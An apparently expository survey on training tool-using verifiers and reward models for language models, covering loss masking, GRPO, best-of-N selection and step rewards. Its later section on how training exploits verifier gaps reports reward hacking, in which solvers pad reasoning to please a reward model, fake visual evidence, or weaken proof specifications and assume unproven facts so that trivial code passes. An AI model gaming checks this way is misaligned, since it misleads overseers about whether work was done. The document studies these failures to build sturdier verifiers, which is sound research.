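A language model can become a worse verifier when it is given tools it hasn't been trained to use. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) let Qwen3-8B, without further training, run Python while it scored responses on IFBench, a test of judging whether responses follow instructions. Its accuracy fell from 55.9% to 27.1%. *MM-VeriAgent* reports a smaller drop, from 34.3% without tools to 26.0% with nine tools, for a 7-billion-parameter model that sorts misleading posts by type. The model has to learn when a tool call is worthwhile and what to conclude from the result.

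The usual training recipe has up to four stages:

1. A strong model, the *teacher*, checks many solutions with tools. Each record of a check contains the plan, any tool calls and their replies, the analysis and the verdict.
2. The developers drop the records that end in a wrong verdict. This is *rejection filtering*.
3. The verifier learns to imitate the remaining records.
4. In some projects, reinforcement learning follows. The verifier writes its own records and earns a reward for each.

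Rejection filtering can leave many bad records in the training data. If half of the solutions are right and the teacher only guesses, half of its worthless records will pass the filter.

### Leaving tool replies out of the loss

During imitation, the model learns to predict each token of a record from everything before it. The tool's replies are an exception. Take a record that checks the claim that there are 5,884 ways to choose 3 items from 34:

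| Part of the record | Written by | Counts in the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Plan: recalculate the number in Python | Verifier | Yes |
| Code: print(34 * 33 * 32 // 6) | Verifier | Yes |
| Reply: 5984 | Python | No |
| Analysis: the solution's number is 100 too low | Verifier | Yes |
| Verdict: false | Verifier | Yes |

The loss is:

loss = −(sum of log *p*(token | everything before it), over the tokens that the verifier writes)

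Xu and colleagues leave tool replies out of the training loss because the model might otherwise memorise them. If the loss covered a reply such as "5984", training would teach the model to produce the number itself, although Python supplies it at test time. The reply remains in the text the model reads, so the model still learns to base its analysis on it.

TIM-PRM is Kuang and colleagues' verifier for problems with images. As written, its loss covers the whole record, including the replies, and the paper doesn't mention leaving them out.

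### TIM-PRM: imitation with extra weight on errors

Kuang and colleagues trained their verifier only by imitation. They started with about 20,100 samples from VisualPRM's training data. The teacher model, Qwen3-VL-30B, checked every step and could call a tool when needed. They kept a sample only if the teacher's judgments matched the labels from rollouts, the same consensus filtering that Alibaba's team used. About 13,000 samples, or 65%, remained.

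The teacher found errors in many solutions that the rollout method had labeled flawless. Some of these solutions probably reached the right answer through a faulty step. The filter drops them because the two methods disagree, so the verifier trains on few such cases.

To keep the verifier from learning to accept nearly everything, the team gave more weight to records of solutions with at least one incorrect step:

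loss = −(average log-probability of error-free records) − *w* × (average log-probability of records with an error)

Suppose 10 of 100 records contain an error. If every record counts equally, those 10 make up 10% of the total weight. If each of them counts ten times, their share rises to 100 out of 190, or 53%. Read literally, the formula averages the records with and without errors separately, which would give the two groups equal weight even at *w* = 1. But the paper calls its method "sample upweighting", so the team more likely multiplied the weight of individual records.

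| Weight *w* | Macro F1 on VisualProcessBench |
|---|---|
| 1 | 56.7 |
| 2 | 58.4 |
| 4 | 59.1 |
| 8 | 60.0 |
| 10 | 60.3 |

Replacing the 2-billion-parameter model that answers the verifier's questions with a larger one added at most 2.1 points, less than the 3.6-point increase from the weighting. The larger model also takes more compute at every check, whereas the weighting adds none after training.

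The score was still rising at 10, the highest weight tested, so the best weight may be higher. The team reports only the combined score, which doesn't show whether heavier weighting also made the verifier reject more correct steps.

### AgentV-RL: learning from its own attempts

Zhang, Fu and colleagues trained AgentV-RL on verdicts about whole solutions. For each mathematics question, they sampled eight solutions and dropped the question if all were right or all were wrong. Had they kept those questions, the verifier could have learned to accept answers to easy questions and reject answers to hard ones without reading them.

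The verifier was first trained to imitate 15,000 records, some from a forward agent and some from a backward agent. Reinforcement learning then used another 50,000 samples. The reward depended only on the verdict, with +1 for a right one and −1 for a wrong one.

The training method, *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), compares several attempts at the same task. AgentV-RL writes eight records for each solution, but four are enough to show the calculation:

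advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the verifier makes four attempts to check the solution that contains 5,884:

| What the verifier does | Verdict | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs Python and gets 5,984 | False | +1 | +0.58 |
| Multiplies by hand and gets 5,984 | False | +1 | +0.58 |
| Complains about undefined notation and never checks the number | False | +1 | +0.58 |
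| Copies 5,884 and accepts it | True | −1 | −1.73 |

The average reward is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.87. Training makes the tokens the verifier wrote in the first three records more likely and those in the last record less likely, and it again leaves out the tool replies.

If only one of the four verdicts had been right, the record with that verdict would have had an advantage of +1.73, so a rare success has a stronger effect than a common one. If all four had been right, every reward would have equalled the average, leaving nothing to learn. Zhang, Fu and colleagues drop such groups. Rewards of 1 and 0 would give the same advantages as +1 and −1, because the formula removes the difference in scale.

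GRPO also limits how far one update can move the model. Xu and colleagues use a variant of GRPO and stop rewarding increases in a token's probability once it reaches 1.3 times its old value. For example, raising a useful token's probability from 40% to more than 52% would bring no further benefit in that update. A separate penalty limits how far the model drifts from a reference version of itself.

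AgentV-RL improved with imitation and again with reinforcement learning, but the second stage also brought new data. *MM-VeriAgent* separates the two effects by using the same 2,000 extra samples in both ways:

| Training, all with the same tools | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Imitation on 8,000 samples | 59.6% |
| Imitation on 10,000 samples | 59.8% |
| Imitation on 8,000, then reinforcement learning on 2,000 | 70.4% |

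The teacher, GPT-5-mini, reached only 57.1% with these tools. More training on the teacher's records added almost nothing, perhaps because the model had already learned what it could from them. Reinforcement learning instead rewarded the model for matching the correct labels. The model made four attempts at each sample, which takes more compute than imitating one record.

Running the tools can take up much of the training time. *MM-VeriAgent* therefore stored the tools' outputs in advance, which cut the time per sample from 40.3 to 6.5 seconds. The stored outputs can be reused because each call only names a tool, and for a given sample the tool's input is always the same post. A verifier that writes a new Python program for each check can't reuse outputs as easily.

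### TIR-Judge: training with and without a teacher

Xu and colleagues' TIR-Judge, published in October 2025, learns to write and run code while judging whole responses. It can score one response, choose the better of two or pick the best from a list. Its roughly 26,000 training examples cover mathematics, programming, instruction following, general chat and safety.

In one test case, a user asked for a letter written entirely in capitals, with at least 40 O's. TIR-Judge wrote a short program, which found 58 capital O's in response A and 60 in response B, but also some lower-case letters in B, and it correctly chose A. The untrained Qwen3-8B counted without a program, got 23 and 20, and chose B, partly on the grounds that B had more O's.

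The reward depends on more than the verdict:

reward = *c* × (0.1 + 0.9 × *f*)

Here *c* is 1 if the verdict is right and 0 otherwise. The other factor, *f*, is 1 if the output has the required format and all the code runs without errors in at most three calls. A right verdict with code that fails to run therefore earns 0.1 instead of 1. On safety and general chat prompts, the judge must also avoid tools to earn the full reward.

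One variant, TIR-Judge-Distill, first learned to imitate about 10,000 records written by Gemini 2.5 Flash and then went through reinforcement learning. The other, TIR-Judge-Zero, started with reinforcement learning, without a teacher model, and then wrote four records for each prompt. For each prompt, the team kept at most one record with a correct verdict, a valid format and working code, preferring short records or those with few tool calls. They trained the original model to imitate these records, applied reinforcement learning again and repeated the cycle.

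The table shows average accuracy on PPE Correctness, a set of five tests whose answers can be checked:

| Judge | 4B, choosing from a pair | 8B, choosing from a pair | 4B, scoring separately | 8B, scoring separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no tool | 60.4% | 65.5% | 60.6% | 61.1% |
| Untrained, with Python | 60.8% | 65.7% | 59.1% | 56.7% |
| TIR-Judge-Distill | 71.3% | 73.0% | 65.9% | 71.0% |
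| TIR-Judge-Zero | 76.3% | 75.7% | 69.8% | 70.3% |

Across six benchmarks and both ways of judging, TIR-Judge-Zero, the version trained without a teacher, won 10 of 12 comparisons with the teacher-trained version at 4 billion parameters but only 4 of 12 at 8 billion. A teacher is therefore not necessary, although these results don't show that it is harmful. TIR-Judge-Zero also went through more rounds of reinforcement learning, which may explain part of its lead at the smaller size.

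To measure how much code execution helped, Xu and colleagues trained another judge on the same data without it. The judge with code execution did better on reasoning and instruction following, while the text-only judge did slightly better on chat and safety.

The 8-billion-parameter TIR-Judge-Zero averaged 75.7% when judging pairs of responses, about the same as RRM-32B, a text-only judge four times its size, which averaged 75.3%. TIR-Judge-Zero trailed on four of the five tests, including graduate-level science (58.5% against 68.4%). It made up the difference on instruction following (80.8% against 60.2%), where a program can often check the requirement directly.

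### Right verdicts from irrelevant checks

The third record in the GRPO example has the same advantage as the first, although its comment about notation is unrelated to the error. TIR-Judge's extra conditions wouldn't prevent this. For example, a program that counts the words in a solution runs without errors, so the record gets the full reward if its verdict happens to be right.

Over many examples, rewarding correct verdicts favours good checks. A verifier that rejects solutions because of their notation will also reject sound ones, and lose reward each time. But shortcuts that usually give the right verdict, such as recognising a familiar answer or rejecting an untidy solution, can earn nearly as much reward as a real check. They fail when the verifier is given different kinds of solutions.

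Labels based on final answers can penalise a verifier for correctly rejecting flawed reasoning. AgentV-RL's training data pair each question with a correct answer, and the labels appear to come from comparing each solution's final answer with that one. If so, a verifier would receive −1 for rejecting a solution that makes two errors but still correctly gives 15% of 80 as 12.

### Rewarding the check itself

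Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, trained judges without tools to prefer well-supported verdicts. Language models split each written judgement into claims and rate it from 0 to 1 in three respects:

- *Soundness*: whether the evidence supports the claims. A conclusion scores no higher than the weakest claim it rests on.
- *Coverage*: whether the judgement deals with the issues that matter for the comparison.
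- *Decision support*: whether the verified claims are enough to justify the verdict.

The quality score is the geometric mean of the three, so one serious weakness lowers it sharply. Ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.43, while their ordinary average is 0.63. The irrelevant complaint about notation might be sound, but it would score badly on coverage because it misses the wrong number. However, a language model also draws up the list of important issues, and an error missing from that list can't lower the score.

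When all the sampled judgements of an example reach the right verdict, the team trains the judge to prefer the one with the best quality score over the one with the worst. AgentV-RL would discard such a group because its rewards are all equal. The comparison below uses the same source data for both kinds of training:

| Judge and benchmark | Trained on verdicts only | Trained on verdicts and quality |
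|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, RM-Bench | 63.3% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, JudgeBench | 39.1% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, RM-Bench | 73.5% | 76.2% |
| Qwen3-8B, JudgeBench | 48.3% | 52.0% |

These gains are in accuracy, so rewarding better reasons also produced better verdicts. *R-Align* (2026) uses a stricter rule that gives a judge a reward of 1 only if its verdict is right and a second model accepts its analysis. DeepSeekMath-V2 checks criticisms in a similar way. The reward still has to depend on the verdict, because when *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) rewarded only the reasons, the judge gave verdicts that contradicted its reasoning.

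*MM-VeriAgent* applies the idea to a verifier with tools. The agent must name the tool replies that support its verdict, and the reward includes:

evidence reward = (items in both the cited and the reference evidence) / (items in either)

If the agent cites replies A, B and C and the reference evidence is A, B and D, the reward is 2/4, or 0.5. The agent receives this reward only if it also identifies the type of misinformation correctly. Without this part of the reward, accuracy was 66.1% instead of 70.4%. The reward tests which evidence the agent cites, but not whether its argument from that evidence is valid.

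### Too many calls, or too few

Most work on needless tool calls concerns solvers. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) defines a call as necessary if a competent model couldn't answer the question correctly without the tool, and penalises every other call. That definition suits a verifier less well, because adding nine numbers in Python provides evidence that doesn't depend on the model's arithmetic, even if a competent model could add them without help.

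*Making Every Tool Call Count* (2026) starts from a list of the evidence each task requires. A judge model decides whether each tool call targets an item on the list and, separately, whether the solver's later reasoning contains the needed information. Calls that target nothing on the list or repeat a successful search reduce the reward. A verifier could learn from the same kind of list, but someone would have to prepare one for each training problem.

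Penalties can also make a model avoid tools before it has learned to use them. Ma and colleagues train a solver that decides for each question whether to zoom in on an image, and they reduce its reward when it zooms and still answers wrongly. To keep it from abandoning the tool, they adjust the reward weights during training. If 80% of the attempts in a batch use the tool, the weight on the reward for successful tool use falls by 0.3, and the weight for succeeding without it rises by 0.3. They remove this adjustment near the end of training.

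The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) says that early versions of the model made only one tool call, regardless of what the task required, because one call was enough to earn the rewards for a right answer and coherent reasoning. The team added a reward for making about as many calls as experts thought the task needed.

### Do the skills carry over to new tools?

*AdaReasoner* (2026) tests a solver with tools that do the same jobs as those in training but have entirely different definitions. The paper reports that its basic training recipe wasn't enough for the solver to use unfamiliar tools robustly. A model can learn a particular tool's name and format without learning when that kind of tool is useful.

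The evidence is weaker for verifiers. AgentV-RL was trained on mathematics with Python, and it scored far above Qwen3-4B in the test with web search, a tool it hadn't trained on. But Mistral Small, an older model with 24 billion parameters, came within three points of AgentV-RL on the same 150 questions, and the paper doesn't say whether the models in the comparison could also search. AgentV-RL's lead over Qwen3-4B may therefore come from having search results rather than from skills learned with Python.

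## What are step verdicts worth in choosing answers and training models?

Step verdicts can be used to choose among several solutions or as rewards for training the solver. Both uses favour the highest-scoring solutions, so the verifier's most harmful mistakes are high scores for wrong solutions.

### Why more solutions can lower accuracy

Suppose a solver gets a problem right 60% of the time, and the verifier scores every right solution 0.8. Most wrong solutions score 0.3, but a few contain a mistake that the verifier misses completely, and these score 0.95. Let *f* be their share of all solutions. Best-of-N picks a right answer only if none of the *N* solutions fools the verifier and at least one is right:

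accuracy = (1 − *f*)^*N* − (0.4 − *f*)^*N*

The first term is the chance that the verifier doesn't mistake any wrong solution for a correct one. The second is the chance that every solution is wrong and the verifier doesn't mistake any of them for correct.

| Solutions that fool the verifier | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 60% | 96% | 92% | 73% |
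| 2% | 60% | 90% | 72% | 27% |

In the last row, the verifier ranks 98% of solutions sensibly, yet using it to choose among 64 solutions is much worse than taking the first one. A set of 64 has a 73% chance of containing at least one wrong solution that the verifier ranks above the correct ones, and a single such solution is enough to make the choice wrong. A majority vote over the same 64 would be right more than 90% of the time.

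Accuracy also depends on how high the misleading solutions score. If they scored 0.8, the same as the right ones, and the verifier broke ties at random, accuracy would level off at about 97%. Real verifiers fall somewhere between these cases. With the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained in 2021, choices improved as the number of solutions rose to about 400, then got worse.

### Checking or voting with the same compute

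Verifiers often beat a majority vote over the same number of solutions, but this comparison ignores the compute that checking takes. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, gave both methods the same budget. One model wrote the solutions and also checked them, so they could measure cost in solutions:

cost = *S* × (1 + λ*V*)

*S* is the number of solutions, *V* the number of checks per solution, and λ the length of a check relative to a solution. If each solution gets 32 checks, each twice as long as the solution, generating and checking four solutions takes as much compute as generating 260 without checks.

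| Solver and test | Compute to match voting | Gain over voting's best result | Compute for that gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH | 8 times | 3.8% | 128 times |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MATH | 64 times | 5.4% | 512 times |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH | 4 times | 1.7% | 64 times |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4 times | 2.5% | 16 times |

The MATH tests used 128 problems, so a gain of 3.8% is at most about five problems. For Llama 3.1 8B, voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions, and checking became the better use of compute only beyond that budget. Checking helped most on hard problems, where it raised the success rate by up to 30% relative to voting. A verifier can pick a right answer even when too few solutions reach it to win a vote.

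Singhi and colleagues also fitted curves to estimate how to divide a growing compute budget between generating solutions and checking them. The curves imply that when compute grows tenfold, the number of solutions should grow about 3.7 times and the number of checks per solution about 2.5 times. A verifier trained for checking needed as little as one-sixteenth of the compute that a prompted model did.

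These verifiers judged whole solutions without tools, so the resources counted don't include code execution or searches. AgentV-RL's lead in choosing among 128 solutions doesn't show whether tools change how verifiers compare with majority voting, because AgentV-RL reports no majority-vote result.

The cost formula suggests that checking is more worthwhile when attempts are expensive. In the VeriHarness experiments, using Gemini 3.5 Flash to select among ten attempts scored about four points higher than a majority vote and added only about 4% to the cost of producing the attempts. Adding an eleventh attempt to the vote would have cost more than the selection and probably wouldn't have closed that gap.

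### Searching with step scores

Best-of-N uses step scores only after the solver has finished, while a tree search uses them to decide which unfinished solutions to continue. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025), in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, tested whether tree search produces better answers. They paired a 7-billion-parameter mathematics solver with Alibaba's filtered PRM of the same size and averaged the results over 23 benchmarks.

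| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Best-of-8, using the score of the last step | 72.7% |
| Beam search: keep the four best partial solutions | 71.9% |
| Greedy search: keep the best of six proposed steps | 71.6% |
| Majority vote over eight solutions | 71.4% |
| Monte Carlo tree search: complete solutions from many points and score the endings | 71.2% |
| Best-first search: always continue the highest-scoring partial solution | 46.0% |

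At least one of the eight independent solutions was right in 79.8% of cases, so even best-of-8 often failed to pick a right answer that was available. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search did about as well as best-of-8, with no statistically significant difference, but generated far more text. Letting the greedy search choose from 20 proposed steps instead of six didn't help. The team also designed a search that kept sampling next steps until the expected improvement in the score no longer justified sampling another, and it reached at most 71.4%.

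Scores were less reliable for early steps. The correlation between a step's score and a correct final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. This explains why Monte Carlo tree search, which uses only the scores of finished solutions, held up better than best-first search. Correlations were also lower on benchmarks unlike the PRM's training data.

Part of this decline would occur even with a perfect judge of validity. A valid third step can come before a mistake in the tenth, so the third step's high score will not predict the final answer. A search needs scores for how likely each step is to lead to a correct answer, but this PRM learned from labels that mix that likelihood with validity. Cinquin and colleagues tested only one solver and one PRM, so a verifier that predicts final answers better might still make the search worthwhile.

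### Adding step scores to the reward

When training rewards only the final answer, every step of an attempt gets the same credit. If a solver makes its only mistake in step 19, training also discourages the 18 good steps before it. Step scores could correct this, but they can also mislead because a PRM gives many wrong solutions high scores.

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, describe a problem that asks for the largest value of (*wx* + *xy* + *yz*) / (*w*² + *x*² + *y*² + *z*²) for positive numbers. The solver wrongly assumes that all four numbers are equal and gets 3/4, but the right answer is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. Every line after that assumption is orderly, and the PRM gives the solution a score of 0.736.

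Their method, PROGRS, compares wrong attempts only with each other. It subtracts the average PRM score of the wrong attempts at the same problem, which is 0.643 here:

advantage = outcome advantage + λ × (PRM score − average PRM score of wrong attempts)

Centring shrinks the bonus from 0.736 to 0.093. If half the attempts are right, a wrong one has an outcome advantage of −1. With λ = 1, the raw score would reduce this penalty to −0.26, but the centred score leaves it at −0.91. If all the attempts are wrong, their outcome advantages are 0, and raw scores would encourage every one of them. Centred scores encourage only those that score above the average wrong attempt.

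PROGRS keeps the raw scores of correct solutions, because subtracting an average from them would narrow the gap between their scores and those of incorrect solutions. It also lowers a solution's score when the PRM's confidence jumps up and down within groups of three steps.

The team trained a solver with 1.5 billion parameters, using eight attempts per problem:

| Reward | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | MinervaMath | OlympiadBench |
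|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 68.4% | 48.8% | 14.6% | 31.3% |
| PROGRS without centring | 67.8% | 54.0% | 20.2% | 30.8% |
| PROGRS without the penalty for unstable scores | 71.8% | 50.5% | 20.2% | 33.5% |
| PROGRS | 74.9% | 59.0% | 22.1% | 35.1% |

Without centring, step scores helped on two benchmarks and slightly hurt on the other two. On MATH-500, the full method with 8 attempts per problem did better than training on final answers with 16, which reached 69.7%. However, this comparison doesn't count the compute a 7-billion-parameter PRM used to read every attempt by a much smaller solver.

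With a 7-billion-parameter solver, PROGRS led on MATH-500, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, but it scored 57.0% on AMC 2023, compared with 66.0% for a solver trained only on final answers.

Giving every wrong attempt the same bonus makes wrong answers as a group more likely. Centring removes that bonus, which changes the expected update, and that change is the purpose of the method. So Rezaei Ravari and colleagues can't be quite right when they also argue that centring leaves the expected update unchanged and only reduces noise.

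### Rewards from checks that can settle a step

A program that can identify good actions can replace the PRM. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses three puzzles for which such programs exist. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, a search finds the shortest solutions. In Sudoku, a solver finds the cells whose numbers are easiest to determine. In Minesweeper, a program calculates the chance that each cell hides a mine.

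An action gets +1 if the program would choose it, 0 if it is legal but not among the program's choices, and −1 if it is illegal. At each point, the model proposes four actions. Training compares their rewards, and the game continues with one of the highest-scoring actions. The reward depends only on the action, so the model can reason badly and still earn +1.

| Training of a 4-billion-parameter model | Sokoban solved | Sudoku solved | Minesweeper solved |
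|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Reward for the final result | 12.2% | 29.0% | 4.2% |
| Step rewards estimated from rollouts | 6.8% | 0.0% | 3.0% |
| Step rewards from the program | 28.4% | 80.6% | 32.6% |

Step rewards estimated from rollouts did worse than no step rewards, so the advantage came from the quality of the rewards, not just their number. When the team flipped the labels (+1 and 0) on a random 20% of legal Sokoban actions, success fell from 28.4% to 14.6%. With 40% flipped, success was 16.8%, close enough to 14.6% that the difference could be noise.

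The methods didn't use equal amounts of compute, and the program also steered each game towards good positions. These programs can already solve the puzzles or, in Minesweeper, play well, so the training is mainly useful if it helps on other tasks. Adding the puzzles to mathematics training raised the average on seven reasoning benchmarks from 49.3% to 52.8%, compared with 51.3% when the puzzle training rewarded only final results.

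For simulated customer service, which has no such program, Yuan and colleagues rewarded the model for actions that matched those of a stronger language model. The trained model succeeded on 46.4% of new airline tasks, compared with 34.8% when it was trained on final results. They did not compare their method with training the model to imitate the stronger one.

Most steps in ordinary reasoning fall between these extremes, since no program can identify the best next step but some steps contain something a program can test. *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (Xu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) rewards only those steps. Its programs check for objects such as an equation, a quotation from a source, or a version of code with a record of its test results. A step that contains nothing they can check doesn't count for or against the attempt.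 A failed check counts as zero.

total reward = *w* × outcome + (1 − *w*) × weighted share of checks passed

With *w* = 0.5, a right answer whose steps pass 60% of the checks earns 0.8, and a wrong answer with the same pass rate earns 0.3. The system trains on outcomes alone for the first 50 updates, then draws a random *w* for each problem.

The team compared several rewards on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. The solver had 4 billion parameters:

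| Reward during training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training | 46.8% |
| Steps only, checked against evidence marked by people | 47.3% |
| Outcome only | 57.7% |
| Outcome, plus steps judged by a language model | 58.3% |
| Outcome, plus the plug-and-play checks | 60.2% |
| Outcome, plus steps checked against evidence marked by people | 61.4% |

Even accurate checks of the evidence helped very little without the outcome reward, because a solver can find the right passages and still answer wrongly. The automatic checks, combined with the outcome reward, produced about two-thirds of the gain from human-marked evidence.

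On MATH-Vision, whose problems include images, the language-model judge did slightly better than the checks (35.2% against 34.5%). The programs could confirm that a crop came from the image and that the answer matched the solver's stated claim, but they couldn't confirm that the claim described the image correctly. Equation checks have the same limit, so 0.6 × 24 = 14.40 would pass in the shirt problem even though the solver had misread "60% off".

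### Are separate step rewards necessary?

Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, argue that ordinary training on outcomes already rewards steps. GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem, and some of them begin with the same words. Suppose three of six attempts share an opening and earn 1, 0 and 0, while the other three earn 0.5 each. The average of all six is 0.42. Leaving out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the total effect on the shared opening is:

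(1 − 0.42) + (0 − 0.42) + (0 − 0.42) ≈ −0.25

The three attempts that share the opening average 0.33, and 3 × (0.33 − 0.42) also gives about −0.25 using the unrounded values. GRPO therefore updates the opening as if it had a step reward of 0.33, which is a Monte Carlo label. The proof assumes one update per batch and equal weight for every token.

In experiments with groups of six attempts, 99.8% of the groups contained some shared opening. The shared openings grew as training went on, but the percentage doesn't show how long they were.

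In the example, training also makes the opening less likely even though it led to the best attempt, and the effect is three times as strong because three attempts share the opening. To correct this flaw, Sullivan and Koller divide the effect on each part by the number of attempts that share it. This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average on five benchmarks from 48.4% to 55.8% in one setting and from 53.9% to 57.4% in another. A smaller Llama model improved in one of two settings. The change needs no verifier and takes almost no extra compute, so anyone proposing separate step rewards should compare them with it.

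There are still good reasons to use step rewards. The hidden reward measures only how often an opening leads to a right answer, so it would reward the mistaken step "multiply 80 by 0.2" if the solver usually recovered from it. Once an attempt differs from all the others, its remaining steps all get the same reward. And when the attempts at a problem are all right or all wrong, outcome rewards give no training signal, while Xu and colleagues' checks can still distinguish well-supported attempts from poorly supported ones.

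The puzzle results also suggest that reliable step rewards can add a lot to outcome training. They are less informative about learned PRMs, whose mistakes a solver can exploit. In the ScalePRM experiments, training on a verifier's verdicts produced a somewhat better solver than training on an answer key, but only after strict formatting rules had blocked one such exploit.

### How training exploits a verifier's gaps

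A benchmark tests a verifier on a fixed set of mistakes. A solver in training keeps changing its outputs and repeats whatever earns a reward, so it can find mistakes that aren't in the benchmark. Sauron caught 97% of the faults planted in finished runs, but a solver trained against it would earn rewards for making faults like the 3% it missed.

Training a solver on scores from a process reward model (PRM) can produce fluent but wrong reasoning. When Rezaei Ravari and colleagues removed centring, the average solution to an AIME 2025 problem grew from 1,157 to 1,274 tokens, while accuracy fell from 10.7% to 8.3%. The drop in accuracy is uncertain because the test has only 30 problems, but the pattern is consistent with a solver that writes more of what the PRM scores highly.

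A solver can also learn to make claims that only look grounded. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer harmless questions about images and refuse dangerous ones. A much larger model then judged how often the outputs exploited the reward instead of doing the task. These are the rates for a 2-billion-parameter model:

| What the reward checked | Clear cases | Ambiguous cases |
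|---|---|---|
| Form of the output | 42.6% | 48.1% |
| Form, and keywords from the reference answer | 25.5% | 30.6% |
| Form, answer keywords, and keywords for visual evidence | 27.7% | 36.7% |

The check for visual evidence made the problem worse. A model could earn the extra reward by naming plausible objects without relying on the image. In a separate experiment with charts, a vision model that judged the meaning of the evidence reduced exploitation. But the same vision model was the judge in both training and evaluation, so the solver may have partly learned to satisfy it.

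Larger models exploited the reward less. When the reward checked only form, the exploitation rate in clear cases fell from 42.6% at 2 billion parameters to 18.3% at 32 billion. Some outputs received a higher reward than the model's output before reinforcement learning, and exploitation was often more common among these than among all outputs. Yao and colleagues conclude that training created new failures and didn't just preserve old ones.

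Formal proof has a different limitation. A program verifier proves that code meets a *specification*, a formal statement of what the code must do, but it can't check whether the specification is worth meeting. Suppose a function must return the position of a given number in a list. If the solver weakens the specification to "the result is at least 0", a function that always returns 0 passes. A solver can also exclude the difficult inputs or instruct the verifier to assume what it should prove.

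Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, give the solver a specification and run an audit that can overrule the verifier. The audit extracts the specification from the submitted program, requires an exact match with the original, and looks for commands that skip part of the proof. The reward puts submissions in this order:

| Submission | Score |
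|---|---|
| Full proof of the original specification | 2 to 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 |
| Full proof of an altered specification | −1 to 0 |
| Proof that assumes something it should have shown | −2 or less |

Within each range, the score depends on how many required facts the verifier could prove. The system fixes the list of required facts before the solver starts, so adding easy facts does not raise the score.

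On the benchmark DafnyBench, a 35-billion-parameter model had to write programs and their proofs. It succeeded on 66.1% of tasks before training, 71.0% after training with a pass-or-fail reward and 93.5% after training with the graded reward. The graded reward can rank attempts even when all of them fail. Both rewards required an honest proof, so this comparison doesn't measure the value of the audit.

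Preserving the specification doesn't guarantee that it covers the real task. In another test, the model had to repair a software repository and write a proof for a small program that described the required behaviour. In the training run that produced the best repairs, the success rate for proofs peaked at 88.1%, while the share of repairs that passed the project's hidden tests peaked at 72.5%.

### Judging by a model, by code or by both

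A program and a language model miss different things when they check an agent's work, so combining them can give a better reward. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes Agent World Model, a system that allows a direct comparison. It generates simulated services, such as shops and calendars, each with its own database. For every task, a program compares the database before and after the agent's run. In the combined method, a language model reads the program's findings and the record of the run, then gives the verdict.

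The team trained agents of three sizes with each kind of reward and tested them on benchmarks outside the training environments:

| Agent and test | Untrained | Model only | Code only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, tool calls (BFCLv3) | 54.9 | 51.9 | 55.7 | 64.5 |
| 8B, tool calls | 53.8 | 55.5 | 60.0 | 65.9 |
| 14B, tool calls | 61.3 | 65.4 | 65.0 | 70.2 |
| 4B, customer service (τ²-bench) | 15.8 | 15.7 | 14.9 | 22.6 |
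| 8B, customer service | 26.4 | 26.4 | 29.6 | 33.5 |
| 14B, customer service | 36.7 | 31.0 | 29.5 | 39.0 |

The combined reward produced the best agent in every row. On a third benchmark, with real online services, it was best at two sizes and tied with the model-only reward at the other. The model-only reward beat the code-only reward in 8 of the 12 comparisons Wang and colleagues report, including all three with real services, although they describe the model-only reward as the weakest.

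Checking runs with code alone produced false failures because a correct run doesn't always change the database as expected. In one case, an agent tried to create a routine, and the database looked the same before and after. A strict program would have marked this as a failure, but the record showed that the agent had achieved what the user wanted. A temporary fault in the simulated service can also cause a false failure. The code-only reward also gave no partial credit, which may partly explain why it did worse.

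A model that only reads the record can make the opposite mistake. After a misleading tool error, another agent created a duplicate calendar event and added a session to it. Each call appeared to succeed, but the event the user meant hadn't changed in the database.

Whether training helps can depend on the reward. On the customer-service tasks, the 14-billion-parameter agent did worse after training with either reward alone than it did before training, and only the combination of the two improved it.
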